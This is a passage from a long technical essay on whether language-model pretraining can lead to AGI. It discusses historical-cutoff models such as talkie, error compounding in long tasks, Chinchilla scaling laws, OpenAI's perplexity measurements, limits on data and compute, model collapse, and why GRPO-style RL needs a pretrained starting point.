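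Averaging and selection fail when everyone is wrong. Medical writing from the 1970s blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, and missed that a bacterium causes many of them. No temperature setting would make a model trained on that writing give the right answer, because hardly any of its sources gave it. The model would have to work out the answer from evidence that its sources had misread or never collected. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill discovery" and say that their framework doesn't cover it.

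### Models that have never heard of relativity

Relativity is the standard test case for discovery. In Patel's reconstruction of Sutton's view, a language model trained on data from 1900 couldn't come up with it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) repeats a similar question from Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

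Researchers now build models that could, in principle, take such a test. They have to train them from scratch, because a modern model fine-tuned on old books keeps what it learned before and so has no true cut-off (*Lüshi-1840*, a 2026 paper on a classical Chinese model). Besides talkie, these models include TypewriterLM. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents it with a benchmark of 2,344 historical events that tests whether the model keeps to its cut-off. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models of the same kind, describes the Ranke-4B family. The training data for *GPT-1905* stop just before Einstein published special relativity. According to its model card, they cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not the photon.

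| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion tokens | 1905 |

Levine and colleagues ran a modest test of whether talkie can go beyond its data, and they don't claim that it has discovered anything. They gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few example programs in Python, a programming language from decades later, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the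 decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

That is a small edit, but it suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, in a language that didn't exist when the training texts were written. Larger models also did better at this task, though the improvement was slow and steady. But they all remained far behind models trained on the web, and they had examples to work from, which nobody could have given Einstein.

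If one of these models failed to find relativity, we would learn little. Talkie's training set is about 1.3 percent of the 20 trillion tokens LeCun gives for a typical modern model, and much of it is badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learns only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or about 70 percent after simple cleaning. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT. Testing that model would still show little about what today's much larger systems could have done with the physics of 1905. Almost no physicist alive in 1905 found relativity either, so failure wouldn't even show that a model was below human level.

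Success would be much more informative, but also hard to trust. Old books often come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some files carry the wrong date. Talkie assigns lower probability to short descriptions of events after 1930 than to descriptions of earlier ones, as it should, yet it has picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The conversational version was also trained using the judgements of a current Claude model. If it produced the equations of relativity, we would first suspect that they were in its training data.

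A base model that perfectly predicted the physics writing of 1905 would mostly write about the ether, the medium in which physicists then thought light travelled, because that is what physicists wrote about. Even if it could derive relativity, the most likely next sentence would not contain it, and lowering the temperature would make relativity even less likely to appear. Someone would have to direct the model towards theories that fit the evidence, by prompting it or rewarding it for them, and the test would then no longer be about imitation alone. It is therefore quite plausible that imitation alone would not have led to relativity, but this suggests that pretraining is insufficient for AGI, not that it is the wrong place to start.

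### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

LeCun has given another reason why imitators should fall short of people, which applies even to familiar tasks. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability e at each step. If the steps are independent, the probability that it gets through n of them without a mistake is

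P(no mistake in n steps) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Over 1,000 steps it is about 0.004 percent. LeCun presented this argument in 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite for its assumptions. (Autoregressive means that a model feeds its own output back in as input.)

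The same formula makes small improvements very valuable. With 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is about 90 percent. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the longest task that a model with accuracy p per step completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, H is about 69 steps when accuracy per step is 99 percent and about 693 when it is 99.9 percent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a benchmark of short questions, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

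LeCun's conclusion assumes that every step has the same chance of error whatever happened before, and that no error can be repaired. People constantly make mistakes in long projects and finish them anyway, because they reread and test their work. Suppose the model makes an error at 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of them before they do any harm. The rate of errors that survive is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent, with no improvement in how it produces each step.

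Many tokens also aren't right or wrong in the way the formula requires. A model that starts a proof with "Suppose" instead of "Let" has made no mistake. The result therefore depends heavily on how often a deviation does lasting damage, and that rate is an assumed input to the formula.

### What the theory of imitation adds

Researchers in robotics and control have studied the problem for longer. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the classic result, published by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. A learner that copies recordings of an expert doing a task with H steps makes errors at a small rate ε in situations the expert would meet. In the worst case, the first error leads to a situation the expert never met, so the learner has no example to copy and fails from then on. The expected loss can then grow in proportion to ε × H².

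The square arises because a longer task offers more chances to go wrong and leaves more to lose afterwards. If each step is worth one point and ε is 0.1 percent, a learner that earns nothing after its first error loses about 5 of 100 points on a 100-step task and about 19 of 200 on a 200-step task. A learner that recovered at the next step would lose only about 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively.

Foster and colleagues show that an imitator can sometimes avoid the squared growth without any new data. Their result applies to learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which pretraining also uses. The losses for single steps add up to the loss for the whole run, so training limits how far complete runs can differ from the expert's. If one network handles every step, can represent the expert, and copies an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the bound on the copy's shortfall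 grows only in proportion to H. If the task as a whole also has a fixed value however many steps it takes, the bound doesn't grow with H at all. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall did not grow on longer tasks, and the results of small tests with generated language were similar but less clear-cut.

But human writing doesn't meet the condition about the expert, because different people continue the same sentence differently, and so does the same person on different days. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with the square of H is unavoidable in general when each step carries its own reward. The growth is only proportional to H under a condition that roughly means a bad step can be made up for later. So, as in the arithmetic, a lot depends on recovery, and the theory supports neither the claim that errors must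 doom every imitator nor the claim that language models are safe from them.

### How models behave in long tasks

One can measure whether language models recover. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying out these simple steps incorrectly.

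Nearly all the models got the first step right, but they soon made mistakes when they had to answer without reasoning first. The best openly available model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones already did single steps almost perfectly.

The models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was too optimistic. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. The models made more mistakes when more of these earlier answers were wrong. Models with over 200 billion parameters had the same weakness.

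One would expect this from an imitator. In human writing, a page with several arithmetic mistakes is likely to contain more, so a network that continues the page faithfully will make some. A base model's uncorrected errors also make further errors more likely, because its predictions depend on what kind of text the page so far appears to be.

Models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this weakness. They were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because RL rewards getting the answer right over continuing the text plausibly, and because the models don't look back at their old answers. Telling ordinary models to check their work did not fully solve the problem, but hiding their earlier answers helped.

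Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn and still get the total right at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four. R1, its reasoning version, did over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 9,750 steps.

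These results support LeCun's suspicion that imitation produces a system whose errors lead to more errors, and that making the system bigger doesn't fix this. But the reasoning models also began with pretraining, and later training removed the defect, at least on this task, so the defect is poor evidence that pretraining is the wrong way to start.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is much easier than most work. The steps are all alike, there is only one correct plan, and a model could in principle do many of the additions at once. An agent working on a real project has many possible actions, and some of its mistakes can't be undone. LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes like deleting the only copy of a file, where noticing the error at the next step doesn't help.

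## How much further pretraining can be scaled

A pretrained model's abilities depend on how well it predicts text, and developers improve its predictions mainly by making it larger and training it on more text. The evidence since late 2024 mostly suggests that this still works, although the supply of human text is limited and each further improvement costs far more than the last. Critics who call pretraining insufficient often add that scaling is already reaching its limits, and many people in the industry agreed with them in late 2024.

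### The scaling law

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, varying the size of the network and the amount of text. People usually call this the Chinchilla paper, after the model the team built with what they had learned. One formula fitted the losses well:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, which are the network's weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. It is above zero for the same reason that no network could average below 1.03 on the kettle sentence. The second term is the extra loss from using a network too small to hold every pattern in the data. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, in which some patterns appear rarely or never.

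The team's constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla itself had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now make both numbers ten times as large. The second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.2, and the third by 10^0.28, about 1.9:

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so this improvement of 0.12 requires a hundred times as much computation. Another hundredfold increase would bring the loss to about 1.75, an improvement of only 0.06. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the part of the loss above the floor. Under the formula, more computation always lowers the loss, but with steeply diminishing returns, at least as measured in loss.

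Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and couldn't. They recovered the data from one of the original charts and fitted the formula again, which gave E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They also pointed out that the original margins of error were implausibly narrow, since margins that tight would have required more than 600,000 training runs and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. With the new constants, the predicted loss in the example is 1.89 instead of 1.97. The two fits give similar answers near the models that DeepMind trained, but they give different values for the floor on loss, which matters more the further one extrapolates.

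All these numbers are also specific to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. A loss of 1.8 on web pages can't be compared with a loss of 0.8 on computer code, because code is much more predictable.

### Why the loss doesn't tell us which abilities appear

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any ability people care about. In Yudkowsky's list of factored products, a network that learns to factor lowers its loss by about 3.04 on each token that requires factoring. If one token in 100,000 is like that, the average loss falls by 0.00003. The improvement of 0.12 in the example above could consist of about 4,000 gains of that size, and the formula predicts their sum but not which gains will occur.

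All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and only counts if every token is right. At 80 percent accuracy per token the model gets 11 percent of the answers, at 90 percent it gets 35 percent, and at 98 percent it gets 82 percent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden abilities arise this way, and that they look gradual when researchers give partial credit. But the jump is real for someone who needs a working program or a valid proof, because partial credit is no use to them. Predicting the jump from the smooth curve also requires knowing in advance how accuracy on those particular tokens will change.

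So a smooth fall in loss is compatible with both optimism and pessimism about AGI. Loss could keep falling as the scaling law predicts while models only get better at predicting details like brand names and timestamps. The fall could also slow drastically, but the last few hundredths of improvement in loss could still bring important capabilities.

### The claim that pretraining had hit a wall

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that "there is no wall".

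OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users were underwhelmed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought its huge new model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic, "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before, but Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5, released that August, had used less training computation than GPT-4.5.

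Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI having a better use for its chips, although it looked like confirmation that scaling was over. Reasoning training was new and still used little computation, so adding computation there improved models more than adding the same amount to pretraining. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 was also barely possible. It would have meant about 10²⁷ operations, and You estimated that this needed at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and probably more. OpenAI had around 500,000 in early 2025 but needed many of them to serve customers and others for experiments, so You thought tying up about half the total for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

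If that explanation is right, the pause should end once the chips arrive and the easy gains from reasoning run low. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining computation than GPT-4.5. Someone who thought pretraining had hit a wall would have expected larger or better pretraining runs to bring little improvement.

The first evidence that pretraining could still bring large gains came from Google. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the project, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training. He said the pretraining gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any his team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Google published no losses or computation figures, so outsiders could not check his claim. There was also some evidence that scale alone is not enough. Transformer notes that xAI's Grok 4 had an exceptionally large pretraining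 run but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, which Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University attributed to weaker algorithms.

OpenAI also introduced new base models in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model came out of "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI trained with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI hasn't said how much computation the training took. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 100 days, 100,000 of them would have performed about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the 10²⁷ that You had not expected before 2027. But those assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two or three, and some of the chips may have been used for reinforcement learning.

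### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

OpenAI then took the unusual step of publishing its pretraining results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how well the company's base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text they didn't see in training. The text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

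OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the average loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). The formula e^(−loss) converts it into the probability the model typically gave the right token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
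| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

OpenAI's chart continues through GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased internal model, though Pachocki writes only that losses are now below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference in the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and then a steep improvement starting with GPT-5.3. He takes this to mean that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

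If that's right, the people who said pretraining had stalled had noticed a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI, but were wrong about the cause. GPT-4.5 did predict text better, as expected from the scaling law for a larger model, but customers still preferred smaller models with better training after pretraining. The later improvement is hard to explain if pretraining had reached its limit. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems that now help with the design.

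The measurement has serious problems, several of which Pachocki lists himself. It covers one company's code, so part of the improvement may come from adding more code to the training data, which Raschka mentions as an example of the unglamorous work that still brings gains. Nobody outside the company can check how similar the held-out code is to the training code. And if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the held-out code, later ones could predict it unusually well.

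The models may also have used different tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Suppose a model has a total loss of 225 on a file. Its average loss per token is 0.90 if the file is cut into 250 tokens and 1.00 if it is cut into 225 longer ones, although the model predicts the file equally well. A switch to longer tokens would therefore hide some progress around 2024 and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, and he says the amount of held-out data is small.

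For a partial comparison, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with the same tokenizer. The model had a loss of 0.819, which Microsoft places in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This shows that another developer can reach such a loss, but it doesn't verify OpenAI's figures for its own models. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that laboratories report loss per byte of text in future, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared.

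Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training computation instead of dates. This is probably the most important omission, because without that plot we can't tell whether the old scaling law still holds or better methods have replaced it with a more favourable one. The floor for this data is also unknown. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, which is about a quarter of GPT-4's avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

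Pachocki also claims that progress on this number brings new abilities. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and they started to produce important results once the company switched to the base model at 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts this account but doesn't accept that the lower number caused the results, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. I think he is right to separate the two. As Pachocki says, the metric misses whatever a model gains from reasoning before it answers, and models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 became far more capable while the metric hardly moved. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers, who caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Still, the loss is the right measure of whether pretraining has stopped improving, and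 OpenAI's went down.

### How much human text is left

Even if larger runs keep working, they need more text. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. He called data the fossil fuel of AI, a comparison Patel later used, and said the field had reached "peak data". As possible successors he mentioned agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model is used. He also showed a chart of brain size against body size in mammals, in which human ancestors follow a steeper line than other species. He argued that biology had found a different scaling law at least once, so AI researchers might too.

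Forecasts of when the text will run out have a mixed record. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* predicted that high-quality text would run out around 2024 and lower-quality text between 2032 and 2040, depending on the method. Developers continued pretraining past 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages could replace many of the books and articles that Epoch AI had counted as high quality.

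The newer estimate, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. The paper expects developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. Its estimate of the stock is fifteen times the 20 trillion tokens that LeCun describes as nearly all the public text on the internet. Part of the gap arises because the effective stock is adjusted for quality and for the fact that a model can usefully train on the same text more than once.

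The Chinchilla team recommended increasing parameters and tokens at the same rate, which comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 10²⁷ operations uses about 58 trillion tokens, and the full stock of 300 trillion would be enough for a run of nearly 3 × 10²⁸. But developers often train a smaller model on more text than this ratio suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and warn that it brings forward the date when the stock runs out. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ operations would need the whole stock.

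These figures leave out private messages, company documents and everything that isn't text. They also assume that developers can obtain public text legally and in practice, which publishers increasingly dispute.

### Repeating text and rewriting it

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with runs of up to 900 billion tokens. Up to four passes over the data were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that the benefit faded, and they fitted a formula for it. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the data is worth

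D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

Four passes over U unique tokens (R = 3 repeats) are worth about 3.7U fresh tokens, or 93 percent of the value of 4U fresh tokens. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4U. Repetition can therefore increase the effective amount of data roughly tenfold, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes some of that gain.

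That limit applies to a particular training method, and newer work suggests that it can move. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how best to train on a fixed amount of text, 200 million tokens, with unlimited computation. Adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made the models worse, because they began to memorise it. The team discouraged memorising with a penalty on large weights about 30 times the usual setting, and improved the results further by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. Together, these changes reached a loss for which the standard approach would have needed about five times as much text. A single network an eighth of the size, trained to copy the averaged predictions, kept 83 percent of the benefit from averaging.

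Another option is to change the prediction task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Each pass hides different tokens, so the network has to make new predictions from the same text, and repeated text stayed nearly as useful as fresh text for about 100 passes. These networks need much more computation to achieve this, which makes them a poor choice today but a good one when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

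Both studies are tiny compared with the training of a leading model. Two hundred million tokens is a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's 20 trillion, and many techniques that help small networks help less as the networks grow. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that the gain will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test near the scale of a leading model. People also learn a language from far fewer words than these models do, so there is no obvious reason to think that current methods are near the limit of what can be learned from text.

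Developers can also have models write new training text. A model that rewrites an encyclopaedia adds no facts to it, but networks learn a fact more reliably from several wordings than from one wording repeated. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this for *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a model of that name. A network that read the original text ten times answered 23.8 percent of the questions on a factual quiz correctly. One that read a single rewritten version ten times got 27.4 percent, and one that read ten rewritten versions once each got 28.9 percent. Rewriting helps a model learn more from human text but does not replace that text.

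Synthetic data can add new information when that information comes from outside the model. If a model writes a thousand programs and the developer keeps the forty that pass their tests, the test results add information that the model lacked. The same is true of keeping only the proofs that a checker accepts. For essays or legal advice, there is no such filter, or the only one is another model's rating.

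### When training on model output degrades a model

Training on model-generated text can make language models worse if the text is neither filtered nor mixed with fresh human text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. After nine generations, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

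When each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare facts, words, styles and opinions disappear first. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions an unusual fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates 1,000 passages to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If none does, no later model can recover the fact from the synthetic text.

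But the experiment depends on throwing the human text away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, the error after n generations of replacement is n times the error of the first. If each generation's output joins the existing pool instead, the multiplier is

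1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. After ten generations the error is 10 times the original in one case and 1.55 times in the other. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool, so its errors matter less and less. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast.

The second case is closer to what developers do, since they still have the older web data. AI-written pages will make new web data worse and harder to sort. That is a reason to expect slower gains from the web of 2028, but little reason to expect models to get worse. The argument that AI-written text will ruin future models seems to me the weakest of the arguments about data.

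### Physical and financial limits to about 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) examined how far electric power, chip production, data and the time signals take to travel between chips would limit training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It found that power and chips were the tightest constraints. A single site might draw only 1 to 5 gigawatts, so the largest runs would probably have to be spread over several sites.

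You's remarks to Transformer imply a similar number. He considers a hundredfold increase every two years unrealistic, since capacity would have to grow tenfold each year, but thinks a hundredfold increase every three years might be possible with ambitious fivefold annual growth. Starting from 10²⁷ in 2027, three years of fivefold growth would give about 1.3 × 10²⁹ in 2030.

Under the Chinchilla recipe, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would call for about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimated stock of text. The scaling law suggests that this shortage wouldn't stop further scaling, because a developer who runs short of text can spend the computation on a larger network. With the 2022 constants, the loss would be 0.037 above the floor with unlimited text and 0.043 above it with 300 trillion effective tokens. With the 2024 constants, the difference is even smaller. The network trained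 on limited text would, however, be almost three times as large and cost correspondingly more to run. If usable text amounted to only 20 trillion tokens, the data term alone would keep the loss at least 0.077 above the floor on the 2022 constants, however large the network. We can't tell from the loss how much those few hundredths matter, and all of these estimates take the formula thousands of times beyond the models that DeepMind fitted it to.

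So limited data will probably make pretraining increasingly hard to scale up to 2030, but money may be the harder limit. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would take it past $1 billion by 2027. Three more years at that rate would take it to about $14 billion. These figures count only the share of the hardware's life that a run uses up, and building the data centres costs many times more. *Transformer* reports that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data centres in 2025 and Alphabet $85 billion in capital expenditure, and that OpenAI's agreements could commit it to more than $1 trillion over the longer term. Spending can't grow several-fold a year for long beyond these levels without exceeding what the economy can pay for. If pretraining hasn't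 led to AGI by the early 2030s, its progress will depend much more on better methods.

Pretraining methods have improved quickly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Four more years at that pace would reduce it by a factor of 64. Pachocki thinks AI systems could speed this up, perhaps with an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. He bases this on how suddenly models began to solve open mathematical problems, but acknowledges that deep learning research relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and chips however good the ideas are.

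Developers might also stop earlier by choice. Pachocki published the measurements partly to propose that laboratories agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other metrics, until they can monitor their models better. He hasn't named a first limit or a date.

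## Why reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model

If pretraining becomes too expensive to scale, developers could put more of their computation into RL. In principle, they could skip pretraining and apply RL to a network with random weights. Developers of language models don't do this because RL strengthens behaviors a model already shows occasionally, and a random network almost never solves a worthwhile problem.

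### One update, step by step

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually full description of its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward rᵢ with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

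Aᵢ is called the advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. If only one is right, it has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer has one of −0.26.

Training then adjusts the weights to make every token in the right answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to each answer's advantage. DeepSeek limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and adds a small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model. Then the model writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

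If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all 16 are right.

### Waiting for the first success

A model that solves a problem with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to solve it once. Suppose the right answer is one particular string of ten tokens, and an untrained network picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, which is about the size of GPT-4's. Then

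p = (1/100,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰

and the first success takes about 10⁵⁰ attempts. A billion computers making a billion attempts a second each would need more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe.

If a base model succeeds once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 answers to the same question has a 15 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of containing at least one success. DeepSeek used 32 questions in each update, so if they were all this hard, about five would give the model something to learn from. At a success rate of one in a million, DeepSeek's whole training run of 10,400 updates and 5.3 million answers would have produced about five successes.

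Chance success is more likely on real problems than in the ten-token example, because many different texts can lead to the right answer. DeepSeek measured progress on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one of these numbers at random would be right about once in a thousand tries. But reinforcing a lucky guess would teach it the answer to one question and nothing about mathematics. RL needs successes that come from a method that also works on other problems, and an untrained network is far less likely to produce one of those than a lucky guess.

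Developers can also raise p by starting with easier problems or giving credit for partial progress, and some game-playing systems have learned from scratch by playing against copies of themselves. So the argument shows that RL needs a starting point from which it sometimes succeeds, but not that this starting point must come from human text. Human text is still the only such starting point anyone has found for most of what language models do.

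### How much a pass or fail can teach

The same point can be put in terms of information. A result that was nearly certain in advance carries little information, and a pass or fail with success rate p carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If someone supplies the answer instead, and the model had given it probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits.

| Success rate p | Average attempts until first success | Most that one pass or fail can carry | Surprise if someone supplies the answer |
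|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.00002 bits | 20 bits |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | practically 0 | 166 bits |

The gap between the last two columns is widest where the model is worst, which is a reason to train on supplied answers first and switch to checking the model's own answers once it is fairly good.

RL also provides feedback less often than pretraining. Patel points out that a model trained on outcomes learns a roughly constant number of bits per episode, and an episode can be tens of thousands of tokens long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that each token of pretraining offers at most 16 bits at the start, when every token seems equally likely, and about 3 bits for most of the run. In RL on reasoning problems, a model may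 write over 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, and on long software tasks it may write a million. He therefore estimates that RL on these long tasks offers something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the same weakness to Patel in October 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw". He objects both to how little signal there is and to how training distributes it. When an attempt ends in the right answer, training makes every token in it more likely, including the wrong turns the model took before it recovered. A person would look back and work out which parts had helped.

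Averaging removes some of this noise. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts pass, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −1. If a useless detour occurs in three of the passing attempts and five of the failing ones, training reinforces it three times and discourages it five times, so it becomes rarer. But this takes many attempts, and a harmless detour that is equally common in both groups may never go away.

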